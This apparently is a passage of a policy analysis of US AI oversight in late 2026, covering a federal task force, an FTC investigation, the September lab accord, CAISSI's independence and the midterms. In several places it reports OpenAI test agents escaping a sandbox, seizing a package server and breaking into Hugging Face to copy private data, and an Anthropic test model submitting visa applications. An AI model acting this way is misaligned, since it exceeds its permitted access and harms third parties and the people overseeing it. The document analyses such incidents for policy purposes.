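Before the task force held that meeting, Curi described two camps inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, including the voluntary model reviews. Sacks and Michael were wary of new regulation or a slowdown because either could reduce competition for the leading AI companies. Both camps have roles in the task force. Bessent and Sacks are members, Michael is a vice chair, and Wiles supervises the group.

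Sacks's reasons were the ones he had given Trump in May, chiefly that reviews would help China and would not stay voluntary. Curi does not quote Bessent or Wiles on theirs, but they revived the June order after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, which suggests they were mainly worried about security. The Treasury also has a direct interest in protecting banks from hackers.

Neither camp is publicly asking for licensing, so the two are closer than they may seem. They disagree about whether the government should have a standing role at all. Sacks and Michael's concern about competition is a strong argument against licensing but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report when a model escapes a sandbox. That requirement would be a small burden and would fall mostly on companies whose models escape.

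Kupor gave Curi a different argument against new laws. He thought it would be a mistake to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory system on it, because the system would have unintended consequences. He also thought rigid legislation could become obsolete almost immediately.

He has a good point about rules with technical thresholds, such as Biden's reporting rule, which more efficient training methods could make obsolete. But Congress could require laboratories to report when a model reaches a system outside its test. That rule would not go out of date as models improved, and would probably become more useful.

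Kupor also suggested that the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies, though he thought it was too early to know. He planned to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries first. Dividing regulation by industry makes sense for many uses of AI, since bank regulators understand lending and energy regulators understand power grids. However, OpenAI's hacking test did not belong to any of these industries. If each agency regulated only the AI used in its own sector, none would be responsible for test environments inside an AI laboratory unless the task force assigned that job to one.

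### A reporting system for AI companies

The task force assigned Michael to build a system for laboratories to alert the government early to breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. That week its leaders warned AI companies that late notice, inadequate corrections and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

Stan reported that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The episode was minor compared with the break-in at Hugging Face, but it shows that the task force was interested in what models do during tests.

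The reporting system is the part of the task force's work most likely to help in a case like July's. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that agents had taken control of the package server, and Hugging Face told law enforcement about an attack by an unknown AI agent in mid-July. If OpenAI had reported its own problem, officials would have had both reports and might have connected them before the companies did on 20 July. They might also have asked OpenAI in June why it was letting the test continue.

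But a company can report only what it has understood, and OpenAI's managers had not understood the early warnings. The task force also has no legal penalty to back its threat about late notice, whereas the FRONTIER Act would legally require prompt reporting.

#### The FTC investigation

Ferguson, one of the task force's vice chairs, also leads the FTC, which opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that had escaped from test environments. METR is the nonprofit that helped review the Hugging Face incident. Stan reported on 4 October that the FTC was expected to send formal demands within weeks. Because the FTC can compel companies to produce documents, it could examine matters that OpenAI excluded from the outside review, including how the agents' behavior arose in training.

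The FTC enforces a ban on unfair business practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that harm, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to apply this rule to Wyndham, a hotel company whose weak computer security had let hackers steal customers' payment details. The agency could argue that running a dangerous test in a badly built sandbox is a similar failure. The injured consumers might be the people whose private data the agents copied from Hugging Face. But this would be a new use of the rule, and a court could find the harm too small.

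The FTC often settles data security cases, and many of the settlement orders have required the company to accept regular outside assessments for 20 years. A company that breaks such an order can face fines. A similar order could cover OpenAI's test environments. Unlike the September accord, it would be binding, but it would apply only to companies the FTC had investigated.

Ferguson's two jobs are hard to combine, because a laboratory that reports an escape to the task force is also informing an official who could take it to court. Some companies may therefore report less unless the government limits how it can use the reports. METR's position is also awkward, because it has the kind of experience an outside auditor under the accord would need.

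### Dates for the September accord

Reports of the task force's October and December meetings do not mention the 10-person board that Trump had considered to oversee the companies. The task force instead assigned the accord to a working group under Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. So the officials supervising the accord all work for the president, and there is still no independent body to tell the public whether the companies are keeping their promises.

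As of 8 November, the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

The task force's leaders met representatives of the six signatories on Thursday 3 December and agreed on dates. The companies are SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each of them promised:

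- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

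Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That is fair, because the accord had no timetable and nobody could say that a company was late. From January, reporters and members of Congress can ask each company whether it has hired its auditor, and a false answer could bring legal trouble. But the companies face no stated penalty for missing a date. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan noted, so a company could meet every December commitment without anyone having inspected any of its tests.

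It is also a little odd that the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will presumably check. This could be useful if the auditors help write better standards, but it could equally mean that companies write standards they already know they can pass.

The accord and the December statement differ by a word that could matter for incidents like July's. The accord requires controls to ensure that models do not hack or access systems in "unintended" ways, while the statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, uses "unexpected". OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into anything, but after the summer's incidents no laboratory could call another escape completely unexpected. The statement probably summarizes the accord loosely and was not meant to weaken it, but a company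 writing its own standards could choose "unexpected" because it is easier to satisfy.

The Jerusalem Post's article, a Reuters report from 4 December, does not name an auditor or a board committee for any of the companies. Two signatories already had arrangements they could build on. OpenAI had a board committee on safety, and Anthropic had an agreement with METR, though that agreement covers particular incidents and is not an audit of all the controls in the accord.

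### The testing center and the White House

The administration relied on the companies to hire their own auditors while it was bringing the government's testers, at the Commerce Department's CAISSI, closer to the White House.

On 12 October The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's senior technology adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

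The center was already weak. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since then. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports.

Critics told the Associated Press they worried that the White House could politicize the center's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on such powerful technology. Others argued that being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

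Both arguments are reasonable. CAISSI was never independent in the way a court is, because it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can fire. Officials who run the model reviews may also have good practical reasons to want the testers nearby. A White House official cited coordination problems to The Information.

The new reporting line and the end of publication are more worrying together than either would be alone. If the center still published its results, outside researchers could compare them with their own tests and might notice a finding that had been softened or left out. Without them, the public has to trust an administration that has promised not to slow the industry down. Nobody outside the US government can tell whether CAISSI has found anything like the unauthorized actions that its British counterpart reported in August.

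CAISSI had no role in how OpenAI ran its own tests, so more independence would not have enabled it to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. But CAISSI is an obvious candidate to inspect laboratories if the government ever assigns that job, and it would then have to be free to report bad news.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. In a statement, it pointed to the new task force and the study of AI risks, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

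### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note to clients dated 17 November, the law firm WilmerHale counted 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44. AI was newly prominent as an issue, and candidates from both parties campaigned on it. WilmerHale identified three main concerns: job losses, electricity bills that voters linked to data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Agents that break out of tests were not among them, so the new members may not treat laboratory safety as their first priority.

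Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass most AI laws in the new Congress. Opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill unless 60 senators vote to proceed, so by WilmerHale's count Democrats would need at least five Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, or at least 34 Republican votes in the House and 12 in the Senate. Bills with sponsors from both parties, such as the FRONTIER Act, therefore have a better chance than the Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence. Trump's position will also matter a great deal, and the task force's advice in February could change it.

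From January, Democrats will control the committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's agreement. WilmerHale expects them to look closely at CAISSI's testing work, changes of leadership and independence, and to ask how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterward. WilmerHale sells advice to companies facing such inquiries, so it has some interest in predicting many of them, but new majorities usually do investigate a president of the other party.

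Committees could demand the unpublished testing framework and ask OpenAI for the internal safety warnings that its executives reportedly dismissed. The White House might resist some demands in court, which can take years, but OpenAI, as a private company, has fewer grounds for refusing.

Congress could also use its control of spending to raise CAISSI's budget on the condition that the center publish its findings. Trump would still have to sign the spending bill, but presidents find it harder to veto a large bill that keeps the government open than a separate bill about AI.

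WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that their commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice supports Kupor's claim that voluntary promises can have legal consequences. It could also lead companies to promise less.

### The encryption warning in December

On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). These systems keep messages, passwords and payments secret and prove that they are genuine. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI explained that the warning followed tests of unreleased models in recent months, in which their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography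 that protects the internet, as Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026) reported.

The administration mainly tried to reassure people. At the 3 December meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a coordinated effort by the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Trump does not appear to have commented publicly on the findings by 5 December. His officials announced no new rule in response, and their latest position on controls was the voluntary deadlines agreed on 3 December.

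The companies' disclosure is some evidence for the administration's voluntary approach. Both laboratories found something dangerous while testing unreleased models, and the government knew about it before the public did, although no published federal rule required the companies to report it. But voluntary disclosure seems to work better for discoveries researchers recognize than for accidents they miss or misunderstand, as OpenAI's staff did in July.

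The government may also have been doing more in private. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on an NSA effort to slow AI down, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime". If his account is right, it is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance in July that companies alone decide when to release their models, and it would mean that Trump's administration was using a form of the slowdown he had publicly rejected in September. Because the models that found the weaknesses were unreleased, such an effort could affect work inside laboratories that the voluntary reviews normally miss, though only on models the NSA knows about.
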